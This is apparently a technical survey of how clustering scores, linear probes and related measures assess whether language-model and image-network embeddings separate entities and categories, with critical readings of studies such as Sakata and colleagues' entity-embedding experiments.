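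Real embeddings can lie on low-dimensional structures, so they may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the count to such data. They divide the data into components and prove that the limit is twice the number of dimensions that the least extended component spans. That number can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a curve that spans all 4,096 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its limit is 8,192 points for boundaries through the origin. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can't fit random labels.

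### Transformations that leave a measure unchanged

Measures can also disagree because they respond differently to transformations of the embeddings. The table covers four kinds. An invertible linear map can stretch and shear the space but keeps flat boundaries flat, while a smooth invertible map can also bend them.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Invertible linear map | Smooth invertible map |
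|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity, inverse purity, neighbourhood overlap, silhouette | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Generalized discrimination value | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Number of coordinates the Gaussian intrinsic probe needs | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Nearest-centroid accuracy after within-class rescaling | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
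| Linear separability | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Accuracy of a linear probe with a penalty on large weights | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Exact intrinsic dimension | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Any invertible linear map preserves linear separability because the probe's weights can be adjusted to match. If the map turns *h* into Ah, changing the weights from *w* to (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives every embedding the same total as before. Purity has no weights to adjust, which is why rescaling two coordinates raised it from 0.5 to 0.9996. If purity rises from one layer to the next while held-out probe accuracy stays the same, the second layer may only have rescaled information that was already there.

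Stretching a coordinate does not change whether entities are linearly separable, but it can change the result of a trained probe. A penalty on large weights discourages a probe from using a coordinate with a small spread, because that coordinate needs a large weight to have much effect. Probes that maximise the margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest embeddings, also depend on scale. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) analyses these probes when noise dimensions outnumber examples, and concludes that whitening makes them less reliant on misleading features. Researchers comparing probe scores therefore need to state how they scaled the embeddings.

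The last row of the table applies only to the exact intrinsic dimension. TwoNN and other estimates don't change under rotation or uniform scaling, but stretching can change them because it can change which mentions are neighbours.

### Dominant coordinates and anisotropy

A few coordinates with very large values can control every score that uses distances. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate then supplies 71% of the total variance, and k-means with two centres will split the data along it. If that coordinate reflects sentence length, the clusters will too. A linear probe or LDA can give that coordinate little weight.

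A coordinate that is large but nearly constant, such as one that equals about 100 in every embedding, cancels out of Euclidean distances but raises all cosine similarities. In this example, two otherwise unrelated embeddings would have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Subtracting the average embedding before computing similarities removes this effect.

Embeddings that favour some directions in this way are anisotropic, and those that use all directions equally are isotropic. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) found that GPT-2's embeddings became steadily less isotropic in the upper layers. Grouping embeddings with k-means and subtracting each cluster's centroid made BERT's and RoBERTa's embeddings almost isotropic. It also made GPT-2's embeddings more isotropic, but they were still far from evenly spread. This correction would be a poor preparation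 for measuring entity separation, because if the clusters matched the entities, subtracting the centroids would remove the differences a researcher wanted to measure.

In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) go further and argue that strict isotropy requires the absence of clusters and so conflicts with linear classification. They assess isotropy with IsoScore, which tests whether the variance is equal in all directions. The claim is too strong under that definition, because whitening the two-entity example gives it equal variance in both directions but leaves the two entities almost perfectly separable. Isotropy does limit how far apart clusters can be relative to the overall spread.

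High-variance directions unrelated to the label also make it harder to predict probe performance without labels. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes that detect which social group a text mentions, in six language models. They measured how strongly the variance was concentrated in its largest direction, expecting more concentration where the groups were easier to separate, but its correlation with probe performance was only 0.09. A label-based estimate of the Mahalanobis distance *s* had a correlation of 0.85 when 30% of the texts mentioned a group.

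### DirectProbe, between clustering and classification

In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) proposed a way to test for linear separability without training a probe. They argued that results depend too much on which classifier is used and how it is trained, since repeated runs of one classifier differed by up to about 8% on a task about the meaning of prepositions. Their method builds clusters from labelled embeddings in four steps.

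1. Put every embedding in a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measured between their centroids.
3. Merge them unless the convex hull of the result overlaps the hull of a cluster with another label. A convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains a set of points.
4. Repeat until no more clusters can merge.

Two sets of points have a flat boundary between them exactly when their convex hulls don't overlap. If the final number of clusters equals the number of labels, there is a flat boundary between every pair of classes. In the XOR example, one entity's two clusters would merge, but the merged cluster's hull would block the other entity's clusters from merging, so the method would end with three clusters for two labels.

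Zhou and Srikumar applied the cluster count to 17 part-of-speech labels. Embeddings from BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and ELMo each produced 17 clusters, while those from RoBERTa-large produced 1,487. A linear classifier fitted the training data perfectly for the first four models and with 99.97% accuracy for RoBERTa-large. The count is therefore a good test of perfect separability but a bad measure of how far the data are from it, because a tiny share of misclassified points raised it almost ninetyfold.

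They also measured the smallest distance between hulls with different labels. Fine-tuning BERT on the part-of-speech task raised this distance from 0.30 to 0.77, while the accuracy of the best classifier rose from 93.6% to 95.95%. But the distance isn't corrected for scale, so it would grow even if fine-tuning made all the vectors longer without improving separation. Comparing labels within the same embeddings avoids this problem. In a task with 45 pairs of labels, the 20 closest pairs accounted for 93% of the classifier's errors.

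DirectProbe's cluster count would be almost useless for entities in the full 4,096-dimensional space. Two entities with 20 mentions each give only 40 points, and by Cover's count, a flat boundary can separate 40 points in general position in that space under any labelling. DirectProbe would therefore report one cluster per label even if the labels were random, unless some entities had thousands of mentions. Reducing the embeddings to 20 dimensions only partly helps, because a flat boundary can still separate about 63% of all labellings of 40 random points. DirectProbe also assigns new embeddings to the nearest hull, so its accuracy on held-out mentions would be a much safer score.

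### When linear probes fail

Hai and Li's theory covers three reasons why a probe might perform poorly: too few examples contain the information, the test is too small, or the embeddings are arranged so that flat boundaries can't separate the groups well. The theory models the two groups as Gaussian clusters with the same covariance. The measure of performance is AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. When every text mentions a group, the best possible AUC is Φ(s/√2).

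This value exceeds 0.997 once *s* reaches 4, so very different degrees of separation give almost the same score. Hai and Li tested GPT-2 in four sizes, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B on gender, race, religion and age. On sentence pairs that differed only in the group they mentioned, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUC of 1.000, although estimates of *s* ranged from 8 to 40. Rewriting the sentences in more natural language roughly halved *s* but barely changed the AUC. Researchers comparing entity separation across models could have the same problem if every probe scores close to 1.

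The standard estimate of *s* can also be much too high. With 768 dimensions, 300 examples and no true separation, it was 3.24, which would imply an AUC of about 0.99. Estimating the centroid difference separately on two halves of the data reduced it to 0.50.

In realistic text, only some examples reveal the label. Hai and Li call the share that do so α the "purity" of the data, which has nothing to do with cluster purity. If *s* is large, the probe ranks a pair correctly whenever at least one of the two texts is informative, and guesses when neither is. The best possible AUC is therefore

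AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

When 30% of texts mention a group, this gives 0.755. The actual probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73, and Hai and Li attribute the gap to the limited training data. Their formula for any *s* predicted the AUC at nine values of α with a median error of 0.015. This agreement is better evidence for the reasoning about uninformative texts than for the geometry, because the prediction hardly depends on *s* at such large separations.

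No classifier can exceed this limit under the model's assumptions, and nonlinear probes usually did worse than linear ones in the experiments. The same reasoning applies to ambiguous names. If most sentences containing "Oxford" didn't show whether they meant the city or the university, a mediocre probe score would be partly due to the sentences, not just the model.

An irrelevant feature may vary along a direction that partly overlaps the one separating the groups. The theory also predicts that this lowers the AUC much more for a probe that follows the line between the centroids than for one that adjusts for the irrelevant variation. For example, if *s* is 6 without the feature, and the feature has a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 with the group direction, the formulas give an AUC of 0.80 for the first probe and 0.9999 for the second. On artificial data, trained probes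 matched the formula for the second type to within 0.005.

Curvature is the third reason. If embeddings lie on a sphere, the straight-line distance between two groups can't exceed the diameter, however far apart they are along the surface. Hai and Li confirmed the resulting limit using artificial spheres. Their curvature estimates for language models were too rough for a similar test, so it is unclear how much curvature affects real probes.

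A small test set can also miss a real signal. If a researcher held out a fifth of the 39 mentions of "Oxford" that refer to the city or the university, the test set would contain about eight. By Hai and Li's criterion, roughly half of all such mentions would have to appear in informative sentences for the test to have a 50% probability of detecting that the probe does better than chance.

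## Experiments on entity mentions in language models

Sakata and colleagues measured purity, inverse purity and linear probe performance on the same entity embeddings in five language models. All three scores were high and peaked about a fifth of the way through the layers. However, the way they prepared the embeddings makes clustering and probing likely to agree, and much of the scores could come from recognising names without using context.

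### Data, models and baselines

The sentences come from ZELDA, a dataset for training models to identify which entity a name refers to. Sakata and colleagues removed entities with fewer than five mentions and sentences longer than 500 tokens, which left 164,516 sentences about 7,877 entities. They count 24,289 "mentions", by which they mean distinct wordings rather than separate occurrences. An average entity has about 3 wordings and 21 occurrences.

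Only 602 of the wordings (2.5%) are ambiguous in this collection, but they appear in 30,082 sentences (18%). In the other 82% of sentences, the name refers to only one entity in the data, so recognising the name is enough to identify the entity.

The five models were GPT-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-2 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while the others have 32 or 40 layers and vectors of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers. Sakata and colleagues entered each sentence twice and kept the vector for the last token of the name in the second copy.

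The experiments compared the models with three baselines that ignore context. The first gives every mention its own random vector. The second gives all mentions with the same wording the same random vector. The third is FastText, which gives similar words similar vectors.

### Scores at different numbers of dimensions

Sakata and colleagues used LDA to compress the model and FastText embeddings to various numbers of dimensions. They generated the random vectors directly at each size, without LDA. The table shows the F1 score combining purity and inverse purity for each model's best layer.

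| Dimensions | Llama-2-7B | GPT-2 | FastText | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | – | – | 0.87 |
| 4,096 | 0.93 | – | – | 0.99 |

In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors had higher F1 scores than every language model, so a high score in that many dimensions is not evidence that a model separates entities. Sakata and colleagues therefore used 20 dimensions for their main experiments, where random vectors score 0.01 and Llama-2-7B scores about 0.9 (0.90 in the main text and 0.91 in the appendix).

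They chose 20 dimensions because F1 rises by less than 0.005 per extra dimension beyond that point. But these small gains add up. Llama-2-7B's F1 rises from 0.91 at 20 dimensions to 0.96 at 200, which more than halves the gap to a perfect score. Some of that gain may be spurious, since the score for random vectors rises to 0.30 over the same range.

Sakata and colleagues conclude that entity information occupies a low-dimensional subspace. Twenty directions separate most of the entities, which is striking because the centroids of 7,877 entities could span thousands. But FastText matched GPT-2 in 20 dimensions and did better than every language model in five dimensions, so low dimensionality isn't specific to models that use context. FastText has an advantage here because it always gives the same wording the same vector, which leaves little spread within each entity. The result also differs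 from what an intrinsic probe would find, because each of the 20 directions can combine all the coordinates of the embedding.

### Ambiguous and variable names

To see how the models handle difficult names, Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against ambiguity and against variability, and measured the area under each curve. This area is roughly an average F1 over all levels of difficulty. They call it AUC, but it is unrelated to the AUC that measures how well a probe ranks examples. The table gives each model's highest score, with the layer in brackets.

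| Embeddings, reduced to 20 dimensions | Ambiguity score | Variability score |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector per mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Random vector per wording | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.80 (12) | 0.66 (6) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 (32) | 0.82 (7) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.89 (10) | 0.84 (6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.88 (8 and 32) | 0.83 (5) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 (13) | 0.83 (4 and 6) |

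The two columns aren't comparable with each other, because Sakata and colleagues scored ambiguity name by name and variability entity by entity.

Random vectors score 0.67 for ambiguity but only 0.01 on the whole collection. This apparent separation has a systematic cause, although Sakata and colleagues dismiss it as coincidental. Each mention is included in the average that forms its entity's centroid, which moves the centroid closer to it. A mention of an ambiguous name has only a few candidate entities, so this shift is often enough to put it in the right cluster. If two entities share a name and have 20 mentions each, all with random 20-dimensional vectors, about 76% of the mentions will be nearest the correct centroid. With five mentions each, about 94% will be.

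The models' ambiguity scores should therefore be compared with 0.67, not with the other two baselines, 0.35 and 0.38. On a scale where random vectors score 0 and perfect separation scores 1, Llama-2-7B would score 0.63 and GPT-2 0.40.

This also affects how to interpret changes between layers. Llama-2-7B's ambiguity score rises from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8, which Sakata and colleagues attribute to context. Most of the increase happens in the first layer, where the score reaches 0.81. At layer 0, every "Oxford" has the same vector. Once the vectors differ between sentences, even irrelevant differences can raise the score. GPT-2 already scores 0.54 at layer 0, probably because, before the first layer, it adds a vector for each token's position in the text, and position is unrelated to the entity. Context seems to help, since 0.87 is well above 0.67, but it may account for only part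 of the rise.

The variability results are easier to interpret because random vectors score almost zero. Llama-2-7B's score rises from 0.29 at layer 0 to 0.82 at layer 7, then falls to 0.64 at the last layer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with entity identification in later layers. The ambiguity score, by contrast, dips slightly in the middle layers and is highest at the last. Late layers therefore still separate entities that share a name, but are worse at grouping different names for the same entity.

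GPT-2's best variability score of 0.66 is only slightly better than FastText's 0.61, so context adds little in GPT-2. The larger models do much better, but all of them do poorly when an entity's names have very little in common. Llama-2-7B's F1 was 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* provides another kind of evidence that early layers connect different names for one entity. In its search for neurons linked to particular entities, the same layer 2 neuron ranked first for "FBI" and its variants. The method also recovered the same neurons for misspellings and names in other languages.

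### Why clustering and probing agreed

The probe was a single linear layer, which Sakata and colleagues trained on 80% of the mentions and tested on the remaining 20%, with the same mix of entities in both sets. They again used 20 dimensions. The probe's F1 was around 0.9 and peaked at about the same depth as purity and inverse purity, layers 6 to 8 in Llama-2-7B. They conclude that entity embeddings are almost linearly separable in the early layers.

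LDA makes this agreement likely because it reduces wide variation in directions irrelevant to the entity, which is a main cause of disagreement. Clustering and probing could disagree strongly on the original embeddings and still agree after LDA.

Morand and colleagues give some reason to expect such irrelevant variation in real embeddings. They trained a linear layer to remove noise that the surrounding text adds to entity vectors, and the model then reproduced entities' names more often. The same layer improved the vectors of different entities, which suggests that context adds noise to them in some of the same directions. LDA would tend to suppress those directions.

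Even without LDA, Sakata and colleagues would largely have been comparing two linear classifiers, since nearest-centroid clustering is a linear rule. The adjusted Rand index showed similar trends, but it is computed from the same clusters, so it isn't an independent check.

The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable because they use different formulas and only the probe was tested on held-out mentions. Both methods could score near 0.9 while getting different mentions right.

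Sakata and colleagues don't state whether they fitted LDA only to the probe's training mentions. A rough calculation from random-matrix theory suggests that fitting it to all the mentions would make little difference to the overall result. If every mention were represented by 4,096 random numbers and LDA used all the labels to choose the best 20 directions, at most a few per cent of mentions would be nearest the correct centroid out of 7,877. The random baseline would therefore have stayed low on the whole collection even with LDA applied to the baseline.

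Omitting the LDA step matters more for ambiguous names. In the example of two entities with 20 mentions each, including it would raise the share of random vectors nearest the correct centroid from 76% to about 89%, which is similar to the models' ambiguity scores. The effect should be smaller for real embeddings, because genuine differences between entities would determine most of the LDA directions, but 0.67 may still be too low a baseline.

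Name recognition is a bigger problem for the probe. A lookup table that returned the most common entity for each name would be right for the 82% of sentences with unambiguous names, except for any names missing from the training set. If it were also right for half of the remaining sentences, it could reach about 91% accuracy without using any context. The probe's F1 of about 0.9 shows that the embeddings preserve enough information to identify the name, but it is weak evidence that they distinguish entities that share a name.

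### Links to the models' answers

If a model confuses two entities internally, its answers might confuse them too. Sakata and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the first test, Llama-2-7B completed statements such as "[X] was founded in" using different names for the same organisation. The test covered 20 organisations that each have similar names and 20 that each have widely varying names. On average, the model gave its most common answer for an organisation 71% of the time when the names were similar and 39% when they varied. Some inconsistent answers were still close. For example, the model gave 1847 as the founding year of "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for "Brothers of Holy Cross".

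Sakata and colleagues see this as evidence that confused embeddings cause inconsistent answers. But they selected the organisations by the spelling of their names, not by how well their embeddings separate. Similar wordings could produce similar answers even if the model had no representation of the organisation. The score also depends on the number of names, since an entity with two names can't score below 50%.

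In the second test, Sakata and colleagues intervened in the model directly. They gave Llama-2-13B a question of the form "Does X refer to A or B?" and replaced the embedding of "X" with the embedding of an entity mention, such as a mention of San Diego. The two options were the correct entity and the one with the most similar embeddings, such as San Francisco. With embeddings from an early layer, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time. Without the replacement, it performed at chance, which is 50%.

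This shows that the embedding contains information the model can use to answer. However, the options include the entities' names, so the model could succeed by matching the spelling of the original mention to one of them. Limiting the test to entities that share a name would rule out this shortcut.

Accuracy tended to be higher for entities with better-separated embeddings, but the correlation was about 0.18. If that figure describes individual entities, separation accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Sakata and colleagues also question whether perfect separation is desirable. A model that gave every mention of an entity the same vector would get a perfect clustering score, but it would lose everything the surrounding sentence adds about that entity.

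*Same Entity, Different Script* found a much larger gap between what a probe could detect and what a model answered. When asked in Marathi whether two names belonged to the same person, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered yes for 35.1% of matching pairs with both names in Latin script and 8.5% with both in Devanagari, the usual script for Marathi.

They then trained a linear probe on the Latin-script pairs and tested it on the Devanagari ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs, was 0.93, compared with 0.53 for the model's own answers. Much of the gap came from the model's bias towards answering no. Adding a constant, chosen using separate pairs, to the model's score for "yes" raised the model's balanced accuracy to 0.88.

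Spelling explains part of the probe's success. A classifier that used five measures of spelling similarity also scored 0.93. When the researchers chose non-matching names with more similar spellings, the classifier's score fell to 0.80, while a probe at another position in the question scored 0.91. That probe therefore detected something beyond the five measures, although this may have been subtler spelling patterns or familiarity with the names.

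The researchers also tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer. They replaced the value of the second name's Devanagari embedding along that direction with the value from a version of the question containing Latin script. This had almost no effect on the model's preference for "yes" over "no", while replacing the whole embedding raised it by 2.54 points on the model's scoring scale. Replacing the value along a direction chosen for its effect on the answer raised it by 1.30. Antverg and Belinkov found a similar mismatch with grammatical labels.

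### Earlier results for BERT

An earlier experiment by the same group avoids the problems with LDA. In *事前学習済み言語モデルによるエンティティの概念化*, Sakata, Yokoi and colleagues (2023) used embeddings from the last layer of BERT and reported no reduction of their 768 dimensions. They measured inverse purity separately for each entity. The data contained 280 people, 87 places and 7,791 words that weren't entity names.

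When only the context varied, 83% of the people and places were fully separated, with every mention nearest the correct centroid. The share fell to 69% when the wording also varied. The English-language paper, *Geometric Locality of Entity Embeddings in Masked Language Models* (2023), similarly reports that BERT could distinguish about 70% of entities. Only 29% of the other words were fully separated.

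Spelling influenced some of the errors. Mentions of the television journalist Stone Phillips mixed with the noun "stone" when the text called him "Stone". Entity type influenced others. When mentions of a person were nearest the wrong centroid, that centroid belonged to another person about half the time, compared with about 1 time in 29 by chance.

The gap between entities and other words is partly due to the number of mentions. Full separation requires every mention to be correct, and people had an average of 31 mentions, while the other words had 121. If 1% of mentions were wrong in both groups, and the errors were independent, about 73% of people but only 30% of other words would be fully separated. Comparing the average share of correct mentions would have been fairer.

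These results are more direct evidence that mentions group by entity at ordinary distances, because the labels didn't reshape the space. But the score still includes each mention in its own entity's centroid, and the experiment had no random baseline to show how much that raised the score. It also didn't include a linear probe.

### Familiar and invented entities in Polish models

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared a linear probe with training-free scores in four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The labels recorded whether an entity was familiar, not which entity it was, so the results don't measure entity separation, but they show how a trained and an untrained measure can differ within the same models.

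The prompts asked who or what an entity was. For each of four types (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. The untrained scores measure how widely activity is spread across the neurons inside a layer at the last token of the prompt. If neuron *i* has activation aᵢ, its share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The inverse participation ratio is Σ pᵢ², and the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. If four neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, the ratio is 0.25, and 1 divided by the ratio is four, the number of active neurons. Unlike intrinsic dimension, this number describes the activity produced by a single prompt.

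The table shows each method's AUC for distinguishing famous athletes from invented ones. The first two columns of scores use each method's best layer. For the other two, Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half.

| Model | Better untrained score (layer) | Probe (layer) | Untrained score, held out | Probe, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 (22) | 0.991 (20) | 0.928 | 0.977 |
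| 4.5B | 0.984 (36) | 1.000 (36) | 0.968 | 0.993 |
| 7B | 0.957 (26) | 0.990 (27) | 0.940 | 0.977 |
| 11B | 0.972 (35) | 0.997 (31) | 0.970 | 0.991 |

The untrained scores depend partly on labels, because Brzezinka used labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two scores. With shuffled labels, this selection produced an AUC of about 0.70 or more in 5% of trials. The real scores are far higher. The results were also similar for famous and obscure real athletes, so invented spellings can't be the main explanation.

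Probe performance rose early and stayed high from about a fifth of the way through each model, while the untrained scores varied sharply between neighbouring layers and tended to peak in the middle. These scores were also sensitive to how Brzezinka limited extreme activations. At layer 22 of the smallest model, a different limit reduced the AUC of the entropy score from about 0.95 to 0.51. A low untrained score at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing there.

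The methods disagreed more when the task was harder. Brzezinka tested whether they could identify which famous athletes the model gave false information about. In the 11B model, the probe had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for the better untrained score. In the 7B model, the untrained score did slightly better than the probe, with 0.75 compared with 0.71, but a single run with shuffled labels had reached 0.82. Each test had only 42 athletes, and Brzezinka reasonably treats the results as inconclusive.

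The models rarely acted on the familiarity signal. Of their 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B often refused when given the same prompts.

The follow-up *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used a less clear-cut test, with 1,200 real Polish entities, ranging from obscure to famous by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. For each of 12 models, it measured how closely each score tracked page views among the real entities. The probe and the untrained scores ranked the models fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.74 calculated from the published averages. But in PLLuM-4B, another Polish-adapted model, the probe had a correlation of 0.29 with page views and the untrained score had none. In Qwen3-4B,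 the untrained score had a correlation of 0.16 and the probe had none.

Brzezinka also changed familiarity inside Gemma-4-12B by adding a single direction to its embeddings at one layer. Moving the embeddings one way along this direction raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and moving them the other way lowered refusals about unknown entities from 73% to zero. This is much stronger evidence that the model can use familiarity than a high probe score is. It doesn't show that the model uses a particular entity's identity in the same way, because a single direction can separate familiar from unfamiliar names but not thousands of entities from one another.

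### A more demanding comparison

Sakata and colleagues' experiments show that 20 directions chosen with labels can separate most of the entities in their data, but the experiments can't show how well mentions group by entity in the original embeddings, or how much clustering and probing disagree there.

Researchers could use the same data to answer both questions by measuring probe accuracy and held-out nearest-centroid accuracy on the original embeddings, then again after LDA. If probe accuracy were high on the original embeddings but nearest-centroid accuracy were low, the entity would be linearly recoverable, but ordinary distances would obscure it. If LDA then closed the gap, the likely cause would be uneven spread within entities.

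Ambiguous names and unseen wordings would each need a separate test, as with any probe. The comparison would also need a baseline in which random vectors of the original length go through the same steps as the embeddings, including LDA.

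## Comparisons of layers within one network

Sakata and colleagues found that clustering and probing peaked at about the same depth for entities, but they had first applied LDA, which makes such agreement likely. On the original embeddings of one network, different measures often peak at different layers. The studies below use labels other than entities, such as image categories or true and false answers, so they show how the measures behave but can't show where language models separate entities.

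### Linear probes and density peaks in image networks

Doimo compared a linear probe with density-peak clustering in two photograph classifiers, ResNet152 and a vision transformer with 24 layers, or blocks. The labels were 300 image categories, such as breeds of dog, and a broader split into animals and objects. The probe learned from five-sixths of the 90,000 images and predicted the labels of the rest.

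In ResNet152, the probe's accuracy on the 300 categories rose almost in a straight line and peaked only at the end of the network. ARI for the clusters stayed near zero until layer 142, then climbed to between 0.55 and 0.6 over the last eleven layers. The network therefore separates the categories gradually as measured by the probe, but suddenly and late as measured by ARI.

Doimo explains that a probe can use its labels to draw a boundary through an evenly spread cloud of points, but density-peak clustering finds two groups only if a sparser region lies between them.

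The two methods also had different inputs in ResNet152. A convolutional layer computes a grid of values for each feature, with one value per position in the image. The probe received the average of each grid, but the clustering used every value, so two photographs of the same animal in different parts of the frame could be far apart. Just before its output, the network averages the grids. At that step, each image keeps only 31% of its nearest neighbours on average, and peaks for single categories appear. The probe's score can't change there because its input was already averaged. Part of the late rise in ARI therefore probably comes from removing information about position.

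The vision transformer allows a fairer comparison, because both methods used the same 1,024 numbers. ARI for the 300 categories started to rise at block 13, and the probe levelled off around block 18. For animals and objects, the corresponding blocks were 7 and 11. Clusters began to form while the probe was still improving, so density peaks can form before the last few layers.

Neighbourhood overlap rose before ARI in ResNet152, even though both depend on distances between the same embeddings.

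| Layer of ResNet152 | Neighbourhood overlap | ARI, 300 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 153 (output) | 0.83 | 0.6 |

This happens because related categories share a peak before they form separate ones. At layer 148, for example, some clusters contained several kinds of bird or several kinds of ship. If 30 clusters each held ten complete categories, ARI would be only 0.18, although every image's nearest neighbours could belong to its own category. Clusters that each held a whole family of people would lower ARI for entities in the same way.

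Neighbourhood overlap also rose earlier than ARI during training. At the output layer, most of its increase came in the first 13 of 90 epochs, while ARI rose steadily until the end.

The gap between neighbourhood overlap and ARI was widest in image-GPT, which learned to predict the next pixel of an image and never saw category labels. At layer 20, its neighbourhood overlap was 0.35, about a hundred times chance level and close to the 0.37 at the output of AlexNet, an older network trained on the labels. Yet ARI was essentially zero at every layer of image-GPT. Images lay near others of the same category, but the categories didn't form separate peaks. Most of the medium-sized clusters around layer 20 consisted almost entirely of animals or almost entirely of objects. This structure didn't raise ARI because each of the two broad groups was spread over many clusters.

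ARI can also show the stage at which a broad distinction organises the space, which a probe can't. In ResNet152, two large peaks appeared at layer 97, one with more animals and the other with more objects. ARI for this split reached 0.22 by layer 142, which for two groups of similar size means that roughly 73% of images were in the matching cluster. It then fell to zero as the peaks broke up into finer categories. The probe for the same split levelled off around layer 124 and stayed flat. Doimo sees this as an advantage of clustering.

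The network may still distinguish animals from objects even though ARI fell. A perfect clustering into the 300 categories would have an ARI of only 0.007 with the two-way split, because it would put most pairs of animals in different clusters. ARI can also fall because of the clustering threshold. In VGG19, another image network, a layer that shrinks the grids moved two large clusters closer together without mixing their members, so the algorithm merged them and ARI fell.

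### Separation ratios for true and false answers

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested whether three language models distinguish true answers from false ones. The study used four datasets of 400 items each, with about as many true labels as false ones. Every item contained a ready-made answer or claim, and the embedding came from its last token. At each block, Aiersilan trained linear probes to predict the label and computed the separation ratio.

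Each table cell lists the block with the best linear probe, then the block with the highest separation ratio. Llama and Mistral have 32 blocks and Qwen has 28. Block 0 is the output of the embedding table, before the first block.

| Collection | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 13 / 14 | 16 / 0 | 19 / 19 |
| HaluEval (questions with a supporting text) | 15 / 32 | 18 / 0 | 19 / 0 |
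| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 17 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| Synthetic statements | 32 / 12 | 18 / 14 | 17 / 18 |

The two measures peaked within one block of each other in only three of the twelve cases. In six, the separation ratio was highest at block 0, where the model hasn't yet combined any information from different words. Aiersilan attributes this to token identity, since the centroids differ if true and false answers tend to end in different tokens. In plots of the embeddings at these blocks, the classes overlap heavily.

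The small samples make such false peaks more likely. With 200 items per class, two classes with identical distributions would typically have a separation ratio of about 0.1, because their estimated centroids differ by chance. The ratio can be higher when most embeddings are identical. For example, if 6 true and 10 false items end in a quotation mark and all the others end in a full stop, the ratio at block 0 is 0.26, even though the difference between 6 and 10 could easily be due to chance. Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the ratio at each block would show which values are too high to be accidental.

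Aiersilan nevertheless treats the separation ratio as confirmation of the probe results, because it rises through the early blocks and levels off where the probes peak. In the six cases where the ratio is highest at block 0, it can follow this pattern only if it first drops and then rises to a level below its starting value. The later rise may still reflect a real separation between true and false answers, but the highest ratio would be a poor criterion for choosing a block.

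Llama's result on HaluEval needs a different explanation, since the separation ratio was highest at the last block. The probe's AUC was about 0.998 from roughly block 12 to block 24. Hai and Li found that an AUC this close to 1 hardly changes as classes move further apart, whereas the separation ratio can keep rising.

### Discrimination values for sentence patterns in BERT

Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, compared the generalized discrimination value (GDV) with the accuracy of linear probes at each of BERT's 12 layers. Their labels were four sentence patterns, as in "wiped the table clean", "rolled the barrel into the cellar", "sent her a letter" and "elbowed his way to the front". They collected 200 sentences of each pattern from fiction.

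The GDV was best at layer 4, where it reached about −0.072. It was calculated from the vector of a special token at the start of the text, which researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. Probes on that token, and on the subject, verb and object, were at chance (25%) at layer 1. From layer 2 onwards, all of them were more than 90% accurate, so their accuracy gives little basis for choosing layer 4 over the other ten.

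Liu and Wu describe layer 4 as the point of best linear separability, but the probes, not the GDV, test that directly. At layer 2, the four patterns still overlapped heavily in a two-dimensional map of the distances, even though a linear rule could already identify most of them.

The size of the GDV helps explain this. With four equally large classes, the lowest possible value is about −0.82, so −0.072 is a weak separation. If distances between embeddings are fairly uniform, a GDV of −0.072 means that the sentence pattern accounts for roughly 15% of the variance after rescaling, which is plenty for a linear probe. The GDV is best at the layer where the pattern accounts for the largest share of the distances, but the size of that share hardly affects a probe.

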